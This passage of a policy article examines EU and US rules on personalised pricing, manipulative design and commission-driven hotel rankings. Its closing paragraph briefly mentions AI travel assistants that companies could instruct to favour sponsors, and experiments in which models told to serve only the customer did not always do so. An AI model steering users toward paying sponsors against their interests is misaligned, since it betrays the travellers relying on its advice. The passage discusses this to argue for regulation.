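Since 2022, EU law has required sellers to tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. This is the EU's only specific notice about personalised prices. It covers hotel rooms booked online but not package holidays. It also doesn't cover airline tickets, where people worry about personalised prices most, because the Consumer Rights Directive exempts passenger transport from all but a few provisions, and the pricing notice isn't one of them.

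Other rules do apply to airlines. The EU's air services regulation forbids them to deny people access to public fares because of nationality or place of residence. EU equality law also bars companies from using characteristics such as race or gender to set prices, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (*Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing*). Neither rule stops an airline from charging Ruth more because she has searched for the same flight six times.

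The GDPR can require a company to explain the logic of an automated decision, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, according to Inside Privacy. Being refused a mortgage would qualify, but paying €30 more for a seat or missing out on a discount, as Tom did, probably wouldn't.

Even where the notice applies, it doesn't have to tell Ruth whether she is paying more or less than other people. If she sees it beside a €600 flat, she learns that her data affected the price but can't tell whether the flat is a bargain.

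### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and add rules on manipulative design and personalisation. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. The law firm Goodwin (2025) expected the act could enter into force by late 2027. It would apply 12 months later, so travellers may have to wait until late 2028 for its protections.

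Its most useful part for travellers is a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has similar wording, but it covers only platforms and excludes practices that fall under consumer or data protection law, which probably include most sales messages on a booking site. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including airlines, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

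The proposal would also blacklist ten design practices as unfair in all circumstances, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A regulator can enforce a blacklist without proving each time that a practice misled somebody. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks existing law often already prohibited these practices, but that having to prove unfairness case by case let them spread.

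The "last room" message in the earlier example would be a harder case. Because it is true, the blacklist probably wouldn't cover it, and a regulator would have to show under the general ban that sending it only to anxious people is manipulative. That seems possible, provided the regulator can see how the site picks the recipients.

The article on personalised prices is much weaker. It would forbid prices based on profiling "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm", but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. That protects privacy, but it also lets a trader avoid the rule by not finding out who is vulnerable, while using a model to charge more to people who behave like vulnerable consumers.

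Experts disagree about how the proposal defines vulnerability. It would treat people as vulnerable if a "specific misfortune or circumstance" of sufficient gravity impairs their judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome its recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable, as well as age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the test is too strict, since exhaustion or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Her worry seems justified in travel, because if the pricing article uses the same test, it would not protect a bereaved traveller whose judgement is sound.

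The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment was a ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The proposed article on adverts is narrower, covering only those that profile minors or use sensitive data such as health records.

The Commission would be able to fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU, or about $1.6 billion for a group with Booking Holdings' 2025 revenue. The Australian penalty for trivago, by contrast, was smaller than the fees trivago admitted receiving from the clicks at issue.

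### New York's notice

New York has gone further on disclosure than any other US state. Since 10 November 2025, companies covered by its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act have had to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions*. The act has several exceptions and doesn't ban such pricing.

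Subscribers to the Washington Post learned from the notice that the newspaper was using an algorithm to set their prices, and a lawsuit followed in June 2026 (Novak (2026), in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*). Such notices are probably most useful to journalists and lawyers, who can do more with the information than a single reader can. A company that expects their scrutiny may decide that personalised prices aren't worth the trouble. Notices are less likely to help shoppers make their own decisions, given how little labels changed people's choices in the experiments with headphones and e-books.

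New York's law would be easier to apply to hotel rooms than to flights. A 1978 federal law bars states from enforcing their own laws relating to airlines' prices, routes and services, and in 1992 the Supreme Court used it to stop states from policing fare advertising. In 1995 the court allowed passengers to sue airlines for breaking promises the airlines had made, which may explain why the passengers suing Delta rely on its contract and privacy policy.

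Federal regulators have divided powers too. The FTC can order airlines to answer questions, as it did in October, but the Department of Transportation polices unfair and deceptive practices by airlines. The nine companies' answers are due by about 12 December. The FTC's earlier study found that pricing firms could use data such as mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts. Its published examples were hypothetical because the agency had to protect confidential information, so the study doesn't show how many customers paid more.

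The FTC has power over booking sites, but since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling it has found it much harder to get customers' money back. Senator Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill in 2026 to restore its power to do so, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026).

State legislators had introduced dozens of privacy and algorithmic pricing bills by March 2026, according to a Future of Privacy Forum review that Nordqvist cites. Some would require notices, and others would restrict particular industries or uses of personal data. The 1978 law is likely to be an obstacle to applying any of them to airlines.

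### The argument in the Senate

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on surveillance pricing on 4 August 2026, four of the five witnesses wanted new limits. Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal said that he and the Republican chair, Josh Hawley, already had a framework for a bill (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Senate Judiciary Hearing Reveals Bipartisan Support for Federal Action*, 2026).

Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate power, argued that existing consumer law fits the problem but that officials seldom enforce it (Hepner (2026), in *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner*). He cites a 2022 case in which seven California district attorneys accused Target of using the location of people's phones to raise prices in its app once they reached a shop, in some cases by $100. In another case, customers accused Farmers Insurance of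 charging more to people it thought less likely to leave. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether general consumer law forbids personalised prices.

Hepner also argues that personalised prices can be misleading in themselves. If a seller tells one customer that the price is $15 while others pay between $12 and $18, the customer may wrongly believe that $15 is the going rate. The argument is stronger for hotels than for flights, because most people know that the passenger in the next seat may have paid a different fare. But many would assume that the other passenger booked earlier, not that the airline had personalised the fares.

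The dissenting witness, pricing scholar Z. John Zhang, expects personalised air fares to lead to price wars. His main evidence in *Written Testimony of Dr. Z. John Zhang* (2026) was airlines. Passengers on the same flight have long paid different fares, yet average US domestic fares have fallen by nearly 40% in real terms over three decades. The industry's total net profit from 1979 to 2024 was only $28 billion, about $0.6 billion a year.

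Those figures show that price differences don't inevitably lead to high fares, but they are weak evidence about the effects of using personal data, because for most of that period fares varied with booking date, demand and ticket conditions rather than with who was buying. Fares may also have fallen because of cheaper competitors, fuller planes and separate charges for bags.

Zhang and Hepner disagree less about competition than their conclusions suggest. Zhang claims that all consumers can gain when markets are competitive and companies' information is accurate. Hepner cites a 2024 paper by Rhodes and Zhou, who found that consumers can do worse when only some of the competing companies can personalise prices. Competition between an airline with twenty years of records on its loyalty members and a newcomer with none looks more like the case Rhodes and Zhou describe. Zhang would target market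 power and abusive surveillance, but a law against either would take years to help a traveller with only one airline to choose from.

Opponents also worry that a ban would end loyalty discounts. Paul Singer, a lawyer who used to work on consumer protection for Texas, told Gizmodo that shoppers who take out a loyalty card knowingly let the shop use their purchases to offer deals. BEUC would avoid this by prohibiting prices based on tracking or profiling unless they are reductions. That would allow Booking.com's Genius discounts, though a company could raise its list price and then discount it for most people. Customers would still benefit, because nobody would have to pay more than the public price.

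### Can people pick the better algorithm?

Another idea is to let people choose who ranks their options. In 1997 the researchers Paul Resnick and Hal Varian imagined shops competing on price while customers used separate recommender systems they chose themselves. A traveller might then see Booking.com's hotels ranked by a consumer group's system.

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people could tell a good ranking from a biased one. The laboratory participants chose from lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. Schleef first measured how much each person disliked risk, so the computer could estimate what every lottery was worth to them. One algorithm ranked lotteries by that worth. The other also took account of the cost to an imaginary platform that paid out the winnings:

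platform score = worth to the participant − expected payout ÷ $10

The table applies both rules to two invented lotteries, assuming a moderately cautious person for whom a payout's worth rises with its square root. A guaranteed $10 has a worth of 1.

| Lottery | Expected payout | Worth to the participant | Platform score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain $5 | $5.00 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| A 75% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | $7.50 | 0.75 | 0 |

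The first algorithm puts the 75% chance on top because the participant slightly prefers it. The second puts the certain $5 on top because it saves the platform $2.50 and the participant hardly minds. A booking site that weighs commission against a traveller's preferences does something similar.

Participants made ten choices with each algorithm. They tended to pick lotteries near the top under both, and their expected winnings were lower with the platform's algorithm. They could then pay to raise their chance of getting the algorithm they preferred for ten final rounds. On average they would pay something for the better algorithm, but those who stood to gain more from it hardly offered more. In the February 2026 version, Schleef estimated that each extra dollar of expected gain raised people's offers by only 15 cents. The July version concludes more bluntly that their offers were largely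 unrelated to what the better algorithm was worth to them.

Choosing a lottery differs from choosing a hotel, and people may care more about a holiday than about a few dollars. But participants had several advantages over Ruth. They knew that different algorithms had ordered the lists, they could see the exact odds of every option, and they had ten rounds of practice with each algorithm. Ruth books once or twice a year and can't see the odds that a hotel's street will be noisy. Schleef does cite a contrary result, an experiment by Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) in which people learned that a ranking algorithm had changed without being told. Most travellers book too rarely to learn much this way.

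Schleef suggests that platforms could charge for a better algorithm. This would help the people who paid, but it would also give platforms a reason to keep the free algorithm mediocre.

### What it costs to restrict data

Lawmakers could instead limit the data that companies may use. The Wayfair simulation suggests that such limits have drawbacks even when they work. How well they protect travellers depends on the problem. Without behavioural data, a site couldn't target anxious travellers with the "last room" message, and an airline couldn't raise a fare because someone had searched for funeral directors.

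Limits on data would do little about steering through commission. trivago's algorithm, the best-documented case of steering in travel, apparently used no information about the person searching, so a strict privacy law would not have changed it. Nor would such a law stop a site from falsely telling every visitor that a hotel is almost full. It might, however, forbid the kind of inference behind a useful model that guesses when parents have forgotten to enter their children.

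Banning particular uses of data, such as setting prices from clicks, makes more sense than banning its collection. Such bans are hard to enforce, because only someone with access to a site's systems can check how it uses clicks, whereas anyone can check whether it has a cookie banner.

### Outside audits

Some of that access exists already. The DSA requires the largest platforms, including Booking.com, to pay for an independent audit every year. The DMA requires an audited description of profiling, which Booking Holdings summarises publicly. But these audits check whether a company meets its legal duties, and no duty limits how much weight commission may have in a ranking. A site can give commission a heavy weight and still pass if it discloses that commission affects the ranking.

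Researchers can't fill the gap from outside. They can collect a site's public results and test whether hotels that pay more rank higher than similar hotels that pay less. But according to Schleef, simulations by Reimers and Waldfogel (2023) show that this kind of comparison doesn't give reliable evidence for or against bias. The hotels that pay more may differ in ways that outsiders can't see.

An internal auditor could rerun a sample of real searches with the weight on commission set to zero and count how often the first hotel changes. The site could then show each ranking to a random group of customers and compare what they pay, how often they cancel and how they rate their stay. It could publish those results without revealing the formula, so they would not help hotels game it.

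The regulator would have to settle the method first. In the trivago case, two experts studied the same algorithm and disagreed widely about how much the price mattered. Differences in what travellers pay and how they rate their stays are harder to dispute than percentages showing how much each factor matters. Audits like this are expensive, so the regulator could reasonably start with the few sites that handle most bookings.

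### A duty of loyalty

The duty of loyalty proposed by the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog could serve as the standard for an audit. Under it, a company that holds people's data may not use it, or design its service, against their interests. Lawyers and financial advisers already owe their clients something similar. Consent wouldn't excuse a breach, so Ruth would not have to read anything or find any settings to be protected.

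Lina Khan, who later ran the FTC, and David Pozen objected to a related proposal, arguing that a company can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders who profit from exploiting them. A booking site has a further conflict because it also works for the hotels. Strict loyalty to the traveller might rule out commission, and sites would then have to charge travellers a fee that many would refuse to pay.

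A narrower duty seems workable. A site could earn commission but could not rank a hotel higher for paying more, and it would have to label any paid positions as adverts. Travel has had a similar rule before. In the early 1980s, some airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used to find flights, and these systems listed their owners' flights first. American regulators banned the practice in 1984, and the EU adopted its own code in 1989. The United States dropped its rules in 2004, after the airlines had sold the systems.

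The case for a duty of loyalty is strongest for AI assistants, because travellers are more likely to treat them as personal advisers. Under this duty, a travel company could not instruct its assistant to favour sponsors at the traveller's expense. The company would also have to test what the assistant does, because the flight experiments showed that telling a model to serve only the customer doesn't always work. To enforce the duty, a regulator would need the system prompt, the list of hotels the assistant received, and a record of what it recommended. Companies don't currently have to show any of these to outsiders.
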